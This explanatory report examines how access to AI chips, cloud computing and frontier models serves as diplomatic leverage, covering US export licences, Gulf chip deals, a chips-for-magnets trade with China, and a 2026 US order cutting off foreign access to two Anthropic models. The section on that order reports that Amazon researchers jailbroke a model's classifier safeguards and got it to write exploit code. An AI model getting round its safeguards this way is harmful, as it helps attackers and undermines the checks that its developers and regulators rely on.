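# Access to frontier AI models as a bargaining chip in interstate diplomacy

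## What does it mean to use AI access as a bargaining chip?

In May 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, agreed to give European partners access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model that it offers only to vetted cybersecurity defenders. OpenAI's rival Anthropic has a more powerful model, Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could examine Mythos, but it seems that no EU government could, Tech Brew reported in *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*. Germany's central bank had already warned that European governments needed to ask for Mythos to protect their banks from cyberattack.

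Companies made those decisions. But a month later, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Only a few companies make them, nearly all American or Chinese. A state with legal authority over these companies (a supplier state) can decide whether the countries that depend on them (recipient states) may keep using their products. It uses that power as a bargaining chip when it makes supply depend on something the recipient does or refrains from doing. This is called conditionality, and governments have long practised it with weapons. It is hard to tell from headlines whether they now do the same with AI, because a government can also cut off a foreign customer for reasons that don't involve a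 bargain.

### What a supplier can give or withhold

"AI access" covers chips, cloud computing, hosted access and model weights. They differ most in how easily the supplier can take them back.

Chips are the physical layer of AI access, since training a frontier model, or running one for millions of users, takes huge numbers of specialised processors. These chips and the data centres that house them are usually called "compute". Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan can still fall under American law. Under the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs most US controls on civilian technology, goods made abroad can need American permission if their makers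 used certain American technology or software. The bureau can stop the next shipment and can even order one already on its way to turn back. But chips already installed in a foreign data centre keep working until they wear out or become outdated, so the supplier's real control is over the recipient's next order. Smuggling also weakens the controls. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all China's compute.

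A customer who cannot buy chips can rent them through the cloud. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and most of them rent some of it out. A provider can close a customer's account far faster than a chip already sold becomes obsolete. The data centre's location complicates this, though. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment study that draws on dozens of interviews, records the worry that a government might one day seize an American data centre on its soil. American law also leaves much of the cloud rental market unrestricted. As of April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Chinese customers could generally rent compute outside China if they passed sanctions screening and kept within limits on its use.

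With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, the user sends it requests over the internet, and the provider can alter it or cut it off at any moment. Most people use frontier models this way, and Stanford HAI found that developers released 45 of 2025's 95 notable models through an API, a hosted interface for other companies' software. Withdrawal can take only hours. The letter with the June 2026 order reached Anthropic in the evening, and the company had disabled both models by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that ordinary contingency planning covers the failure of a supplier's computers but misses the risk that the law will forbid the supplier to provide the service. In that case, the customer usually has no claim under its contract.

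Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and whoever has a copy of them has, in effect, a copy of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret. Other developers, including the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba, publish theirs, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run these open-weight models. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. US export rules do not restrict them either, because a Bureau of Industry and Security provision exempts software that its owner has made public without restriction. That provision predates today's models and does not mention weights. A government can still block the next release, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could do this to the states that now treat Chinese models as insurance against Washington. Those states also need chips to run open-weight models, and chips are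 where American control is strongest.

### How much of this two countries hold

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. All other countries share less than a fifth. The American share is still growing and reached 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report on Epoch's figures.

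China's share depends on how it is counted. 何 reports that it is about 18% by number of chips, but many of those chips are weaker models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by ownership and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Neither figure means China is a rival supplier of hardware to the rest of the world. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

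The United States and China are much closer in model development. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from American developers in 2025, 30 from Chinese developers and 5 from South Korea, which came third. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and the tally includes only models that curators judged to meet it. Epoch AI, using data to the end of 2025, found that every model that led in capability since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

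The United States and China have different leverage as suppliers. The United States dominates chips, cloud computing and the best hosted models, all of which it can withhold or withdraw to some degree. China has few chips to spare and has already given away many of its best-known models.

### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a particular use. Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the exporter, not the foreign customer, applies for the licence. A chip company, for example, would describe the goods, their purpose and everyone involved in the deal, and the bureau would check how reliable those parties are. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application, and a department that receives it has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions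 or refusal. Disagreements go through a series of committees and, if unresolved, to the president.

The licence review has a 90-day limit, but the clock can be paused. One reason for a pause is that the bureau would refuse the licence unless the recipient's government promised that the item would be put to a suitable use. The State Department then asks that government for the promise, so a company's application becomes a matter between two states. The procedure also leaves room for negotiation with the exporter. When the bureau intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the exporter what changes, if any, would make it reconsider.

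A licence normally lasts four years, but the bureau may revise, suspend or revoke it at any time "without notice". It therefore gives little assurance to a country deciding whether to build its hospitals or its army around imported AI.

The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement by sending an unpublished letter to a single company. Just Security describes these "is-informed" letters as a fairly regular tool in the chip trade with China, where they usually concern specific customers.

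American export rules depend on who receives a technology as well as whether it crosses a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a "foreign person" as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups such as refugees. The term also includes foreign governments, international organisations and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. A French engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person, but a French colleague with a green card is not. If their employer shows the first engineer controlled technology or source code, it has made a "deemed export" under *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, although nothing has left California. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, says the law treats this as an export to the engineer's most recent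 country of citizenship or permanent residency. It remains unsettled whether a model's reply to a foreigner's question is an export, as the Harvard Law Review observed after the June order.

A rule restricting access by foreign persons is hard to apply to a company that serves the public over the internet. The company may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these establishes citizenship. A request from Chicago may come from a Brazilian student, and one from Paris may come from an American on holiday. A company can crudely block a country by refusing connections from it, but to exclude foreigners it would have to check the citizenship of every user, including Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to do that, as the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, so the restriction on foreigners led it to shut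 off access for everyone.

### Denial, leverage and the form of the offer

A supplier may refuse a licence as a form of denial or to gain leverage. Denial means withholding an item because of what the recipient could do with it, without wanting anything in exchange. Leverage is the ability to change the recipient's behaviour by offering supply, threatening to withdraw it or restoring it.

Winter-Levy found both outlooks in Washington at the end of 2024. Advocates of "control" wanted to keep the most advanced AI inside a small club of allies. They thought it dangerous for others to have the technology, and that no concession would make up for the danger. Advocates of "leverage" wanted to sell, provided that buyers also made geopolitical or technological concessions. Advocates of "diffusion", a third camp, wanted American companies to sell as widely and as fast as possible, before Chinese competitors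 could establish themselves. Winter-Levy calls these groupings crude and expects officials to mix them.

The same licence requirement can serve either outlook, so the legal instrument does not show which one lies behind it. Commentators disagreed over the June 2026 order for this reason. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, argues that the order was a disputed safety measure and that it affected foreigners only because export law was the available tool. On that reading, the order was denial, even if it looked alarming from Paris.

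Leverage can take the form of an inducement or a threat. An inducement offers supply that the recipient does not yet have, whereas a threat puts at risk supply that it already relies on. The line between them depends on what the recipient had reason to expect. For example, a supplier might tell a government that its chips will arrive once it signs a defence agreement. If nobody had promised the government chips before, this is an offer. If it already had a firm, unconditional promise, its ministers will hear a threat, whatever the supplier's diplomats call it. The four layers probably also suit different uses. Chips suit inducements because the supplier's hold weakens on delivery, while hosted access suits threats because the hold never weakens.

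### A test for calling something a bargaining chip

A restriction on AI is a bargaining chip when it meets four conditions.

1. The supplier made a demand of the recipient state. A public statement counts, and so does solid reporting of a private one. The recipient's guess at what the supplier would like does not.
2. The demand goes beyond the risk posed by the item. Guards at a data centre have to do with the safety of the chips inside it. A vote at the United Nations does not.
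3. Supply depends on the answer. Governments often discuss technology and trade in the same week, and that alone does not tie one to the other.
4. Compliance restores supply or secures it. If the supplier would cut the recipient off regardless, the recipient has nothing to buy. Where a recipient refuses, what matters is whether it had an assurance, meaning a credible promise that supply would continue if it complied.

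OpenAI's offer to Europe does not meet the first of these, at least on the public record. Tech Brew reported no demand on any European government and attributed the offer at least partly to competition with Anthropic.

Suppose a small country runs its tax office on a hosted model from abroad. The supplier state's trade minister announces that access will end on 1 March unless the country repeals a levy on foreign internet companies. The levy is unrelated to any harm the model could do. Parliament repeals the levy in February, the minister signs a two-year guarantee, and the service continues. This case meets all four conditions of the test, and it is a threat rather than an inducement.

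Suppose a supplier holds up a licence for 20,000 chips because the buyer, a university, shares its campus with a missile laboratory. The supplier asks the university's government for a separate building, a list of users and two inspections a year. The government agrees and the chips arrive. Although supply depended on meeting these demands, the supplier did not use access as a bargaining chip, because each demand made the chips less likely to help design missiles. It would have done so if it had also required the government to buy the supplier's fighter aircraft.

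Real demands can be harder to classify, and the second condition is the hardest to apply. A supplier might want a recipient to remove equipment made by a rival power. Removing it from the building that houses the chips could prevent theft or spying, which are risks of supplying the chips. Removing it from the whole country's telephone network would do much less to protect the chips and much more to align the recipient with the supplier. A fair test is whether a narrower request would have dealt with the same risk. If so, the rest of the demand is a concession sought in exchange for access.

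## What have governments asked for in return for AI chips?

When the United States began restricting exports of AI chips in October 2022, it aimed to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute they needed for frontier models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US government named no concession that would end the restrictions. A year later it extended the licence requirement to much of the Middle East, largely because officials feared that chips sold there would end up in China. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had the money and energy for huge data centres, but they now needed US permission to import the chips for them.

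### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would remain barred. Every other country would face a national cap, with several ways to get more, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The limits for this middle tier, counted in advanced GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), were as follows:

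| Buyer | Chips allowed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone placing a small order | About 1,700, outside the national cap | None, and no licence |
| All ordinary buyers in one country | 50,000 | Exporters apply for licences |
| The same, if the government signs an arrangement with Washington | 100,000 | Align export controls, technology security and clean-energy efforts with the United States |
| A company with "National Verified End User" status | 320,000 over two years | Meet American security standards |

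Companies from the allied countries could also earn a global version of the trusted status and place up to 7% of their AI capacity in a given country outside the allied group. The White House wanted them to expand abroad but train frontier models at home.

Most of these conditions addressed the risk that someone would steal or divert the chips. Trusted companies had to meet rules on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The doubled cap was closer to a bargain, because supply depended on a government's signature and the demand for clean energy had little to do with keeping chips out of Chinese hands. This demand was small, but it went beyond the risk posed by the chips, and on paper it meets all four conditions of the test. However, the assurance was weak,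 because the bureau declined to say what any country's allocation would be in later years.

No government ever had to decide whether to accept the offer, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the diplomatic damage from downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The bureau promised a replacement.

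The old text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. It required a licence worldwide, but the bureau chose to enforce this only for certain groups of countries and for companies headquartered in China or other embargoed places, wherever those companies operated. Buyers in most of the world could therefore import chips without a licence, even though the rule still required one.

### The Gulf deals

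On the day of that announcement, President Trump was in Riyadh at the start of a Gulf tour. Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, a figure it raised to almost $1 trillion in November 2025. The UAE had already pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years. These totals cover many industries, so they are not the price of the chips. The UAE also made a narrower promise about AI, to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home.

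In return the UAE could expect a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which would draw about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. Journalists reported a figure of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, but the official announcements included no number. Licences came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. American companies building in the Gulf received separate licences.

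The UAE got much more in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), its government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive AI chips without a licence. So can two AI companies based in the UAE and a list of American ones. State-owned corporations are not covered automatically, and other companies must ask the bureau for approval. The rule also eased exports of some military goods, satellites and nuclear-power technology. It moved the UAE into a tier that includes Japan and South Korea, as Hawkins (2026) noted in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*.

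What officials said and did shows that the American data centres were part of a bargain for the chips, although the regulation leaves this out. The data centres have no bearing on whether chips in Abu Dhabi are safe, so they easily meet the second condition of the test. Their link to the supply of chips is harder to prove, because no clause in the regulation cancels the UAE's access if it fails to invest. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced the licence-free chips and, in the next sentence, recorded that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments. The Commerce Department had also described investment as part of the model for its Gulf agreements four months earlier.

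The UAE secured a supply of chips by complying, but its access is less secure than the word "ally" suggests. Export rules are exempt from the usual requirements for public notice and comment, so the bureau could put this rule into force on the day it was announced. A later administration could remove the UAE from the favoured tier just as fast.

The bureau also credited the UAE with supporting the American military operation Epic Fury. This was a reward for help the UAE had already given. Without evidence that Washington had asked for that help and offered chips in return, the case does not meet the test. Other governments may still conclude that similar support could earn them an upgrade.

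The regulation does contain one demand, that the two UAE-based AI companies become American companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply to keep their approved status. This has a security rationale, since American ownership would make them easier to police. But inspections and reporting would have served much of the same purpose without moving the companies into another country.

The security terms are more conventional and don't go beyond the risk posed by the chips. The bureau keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to catch smuggling. Saudi Arabia had to give government-to-government assurances before it could buy advanced chips, according to a document that Alper and Nellis described for Reuters in March 2026.

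The United States had earlier pressed for limits on Chinese ties. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, which cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. Removing the equipment had a security purpose, because it could give China access to a data centre's systems. Owning shares in a Chinese internet company would not directly create that risk, so selling them looks more like a political concession to show that G42 sided with the United States.

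The bureau justified the UAE's upgrade by citing military cooperation, trade, investment and the protection of technology, but not human rights. The upgrade also covers some goods that the United States restricts under "crime control" rules, which are partly meant to keep police equipment from governments that would abuse it. Langlois, in *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE*, calls the country one of the world's leading digital police states and argues that the Gulf deals do not address what its rulers will do with AI. He would allow cooperation on low-risk uses such as healthcare and urban planning, but would rule out any deal that breached basic human-rights standards.

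Such a term would be hard to keep to, even though it would be easy to write. Langlois himself recalls that President Biden restricted sales of offensive weapons to Saudi Arabia over its bombing of Yemen and later reversed the decision.

### The plan to charge everyone

In March 2026 the Commerce Department was considering similar terms for the whole world. The draft that Alper and Nellis saw rose in steps with the size of the purchase:

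- Installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. To be exempt, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to run software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster.
- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to Washington.
- For up to 200,000, American export control officials might also visit the site.
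- From 200,000 upwards, the foreign country might have to invest in American AI data centres or provide security guarantees.

The lower steps are meant to track the chips. If officials chose investment, the top step would have met the first three conditions of the test in a single document. The fourth would have depended on whether the licence followed. The draft also reversed Biden's approach, which exempted close allies from most restrictions. Saif Khan, a former national security official under Biden, told Reuters that the draft might help against smuggling, but that its global reach suggested officials intended to use controls "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

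The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules. It said they would follow its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and that officials were talking about "formalizing that approach". Eight days after the Reuters report, the department withdrew the draft. Bloomberg Government reported in *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) that an official called the discussions preliminary. So no general rule made foreign investment a condition of a chip licence. The withdrawal did not stop the department from negotiating country by country, and the UAE's upgrade came four months later.

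### Chips for magnets

Officials have been most open about a trade in the case of China. The chip was the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier American limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too, because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. Washington was denying China the chip for a stated security reason and asked Beijing for nothing in return.

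That same month, China responded to American tariffs with its own export restriction, requiring licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers depend on these magnets, and China makes most of the world's supply. Factories outside China soon ran short. The United States added pressure in May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted that restriction in early July after the two governments agreed on a way to resume rare-earth exports.

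Nvidia announced in mid-July that the US government had promised to license the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had put the chip into its trade deal on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 controls as a negotiating chip in the talks with China. By their account, the case meets all four conditions: Washington wanted magnets, which have nothing to do with how a Chinese laboratory might use an H20, chip sales depended on the deal, and the deal restored those sales.

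In July, the United States restored China's access to Nvidia's H20 chip to recover a supply of magnets that it badly needed and that China had cut off. One could equally say that China used magnets as leverage over American chip policy. The exchange also damaged the security argument for restricting the H20 in April, since getting magnets back did not make the chip any safer to sell.

The two sides repeated the exchange on a larger scale that autumn. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls on rare earths, then agreed to suspend them for a year. The United States in turn suspended a new rule, also for a year, that extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it. The United States had again eased an export control, though this one was not specific to AI chips.

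### The government's cut, and China's refusal to buy

In August 2025 Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of certain AI chips to China, including the H20, in exchange for export licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The US government asked nothing of the Chinese government, so the deal fails the first condition of the test, even if the companies might have passed some of the cost on to Chinese buyers.

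At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the H20 contained a "back door" through which outsiders could track or disable it, which Nvidia denied. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and in November Nvidia told investors that the large orders it had hoped for had not come. By discouraging purchases, Beijing gave up computing power that its AI companies wanted, but it kept customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers and denied Washington a supply that it could later threaten to cut.

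In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second most powerful type of chip, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. On 13 January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. Exporters must provide technical, business, end-user and US-market certifications, including the names of customers' remote users in certain countries, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). These conditions guard against misuse and protect American buyers from shortages, but none is a demand on the Chinese government.

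The government's share was legally difficult because the Export Control Reform Act forbids the department to charge fees for handling licence applications. A day after the rule came out, Trump proclaimed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. Nvidia makes most of its chips abroad, so the government could collect the money when the H200 entered the United States on its way to China. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may have been a way around the ban on fees. The tariff's narrow scope fits that interpretation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it applies to chips within two narrow ranges of processing power and memory speed, and the White House named the H200 and the MI325X as examples.

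China did not rush to accept this offer either. In March 2026 Alper and Nellis reported that American security requirements were holding up shipments and might lead China to abandon the purchases. Security requirements that protect the supplier can make a sale less attractive to a buyer who already suspects the supplier of spying.

### Chip policy in December 2026

The latest change is a return to denying access. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of the rental route through which Chinese companies used American chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already serve such customers above this level have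 90 days to obtain a licence or they "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips will be sent on to China. It removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

There is no public record of Washington asking the five governments for anything in return. Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* describes trade deals that Malaysia and Thailand signed with Trump in October 2025, which were meant to secure critical minerals for American AI infrastructure. The new requirement still applies to both countries. Washington also seeks cooperation on supply chains through Pax Silica, a coalition it leads. The requirement gives American officials something to trade in future, since all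 five countries now have a reason to ask for an exemption.

Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without waiting for a licence, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian company competing with them must wait. Together with the deadline for the two companies in the UAE, this makes American ownership one of the surest ways to get chips abroad. Favouring American companies has a security rationale, because they are easier to supervise, but it also brings them business.

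The way the November rule was made makes the next one hard to predict. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to that scandal. Huang returned after 11 days. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and some members of Congress want their own vote on chip exports.

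### Should the United States sell widely?

The US government argues for broad export on the grounds that countries which build on American technology will stay close to the United States. Trump's order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, seeks worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models to strengthen alliances and preserve American dominance. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, opposes exporting compute to China but favours exporting it to other countries.

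One commercial argument for export is that the first supplier gains a lasting advantage, because once a ministry or bank has built its software around one company's cloud, moving to another is slow and expensive. Winter-Levy reports that supporters of export also point to commercial satellites, where they believe strict American controls may have helped foreign competitors grow. Restricted buyers can also turn to other countries. Saudi Arabia invested $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu while it faced limits on American chips.

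This argument is weaker for chips than for models. China has few chips to spare, so a Gulf state that the United States turned away in 2026 could not order the same data centre from China instead. That scarcity is also why the United States could ask for investment. The argument would be stronger if Chinese production caught up, and buyers who remember American refusals may then be the first to switch to Chinese suppliers.

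Opponents of broad export worry first about diversion. Chips can be smuggled, rented to Chinese companies or studied by spies, and the November rule is an admission that rental had become a serious gap. Winter-Levy adds that a host government may itself steal information. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 to do so, and they would find it easier to infiltrate a data centre in their own country. Inspections, lists of users and American operators can reduce these risks, though they cause some delay and loss of goodwill.

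These conditions do much less about the other objection, that exports strengthen authoritarian governments. Police can use a chip to track a dissident even if it stays in the approved building, under the approved owner, and passes every inspection. Matching investment in American data centres does not prevent that either. Langlois also doubts that the deals secure loyalty, noting that the UAE continued to lean towards Beijing when Biden pressed it over its dealings with China.

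## What happened when Washington cut off foreign access to two AI models?

The US government has required licences for many chip exports for years, but until June 2026 American companies mostly decided which foreigners could use their hosted models. The dispute that changed this began with a model Anthropic had chosen not to release to the public.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. It had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Attackers can exploit such flaws as easily as defenders can repair them. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google,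 Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations also received access.

The launch partners were all American, which frustrated some foreign diplomats even before Washington cut off access in June, according to Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026). Britain had better access than most countries. Its AI Security Institute tested the model in April and found that it was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That month, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

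On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The Financial Times learned that the countries included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. By then Anthropic had also offered Mythos to the European Union after weeks of negotiation.

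The US government already had a say in who received the model. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune account that draws partly on the Washington Post, officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other news reports identified the company as SK Telecom, and SK replied that there was no basis for linking it with China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request, but the longer list had already damaged officials' trust in Anthropic.

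### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around the safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June.

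The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and by 10 p.m. both models were offline.

*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) carries a report by Bloomberg, which obtained the letter. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to have a licence to send either model anywhere in the world or provide it to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. The order therefore covered allied governments, foreign companies, students on temporary visas and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company failed to comply.

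Anthropic's older models stayed available. Americans in the United States could still legally use the two new models, but they lost access because the company could not check its users' citizenship. Business customers had a similar problem, since an American company may employ foreigners. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality.

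The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that the Commerce Department often uses for chip exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the rules behind the order fit it poorly. One provision that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order also applied to Canadians and Belgians. Another allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

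It was also doubtful that Anthropic exported anything when a foreigner used its models. A deemed export requires a company to release technology or source code to a foreigner. Users see a model's answers but never its weights or code, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has treated ordinary cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government's best reply is probably that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which a rival laboratory sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules still don't treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export.

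Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had no statutory authority for the directive. A week later the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. An administration official gave Axios a fuller account, reported in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), which broke the story. The official said that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A source close to Anthropic disputed part of this and told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no earlier sign that officials saw the export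 of Fable as a threat.

The jailbreak probably triggered the cutoff but was not the only reason for it. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to the Washington Post. Officials were also reportedly worried that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If so, foreigners cut off from Fable 5 could still do everything in Amazon's report with other models. The argument is much weaker for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and which Anthropic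 itself considered too dangerous for general release.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part in the cutoff. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company sought limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A senior Pentagon official had also publicly called its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a liar. Even if animosity did play a part, its target was an American company, not the foreign governments that lost access along with everyone else.

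### The G7 talks

Three days after the cut-off, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Évian-les-Bains, France. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. They spoke mainly to Lutnick, according to diplomats quoted in *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

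A scheme like this could easily become a bargain, because the supplier would decide what a country must do to count as trusted. But the diplomats did not mention anything a country would have to give in return. The White House said only that it was in touch with its allies and still committed to addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

A senior White House official was blunter in a New York Post story that the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted: "It's all about working things through with Dario [Amodei]." The allies could do little about that. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Trump, Amodei and other AI executives joined a meeting with European leaders at the summit but did not discuss the directive or reach a conclusion on access. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned the other leaders that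 the ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

### How access returned

Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to more than 100 listed American organisations, including large companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms, which also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

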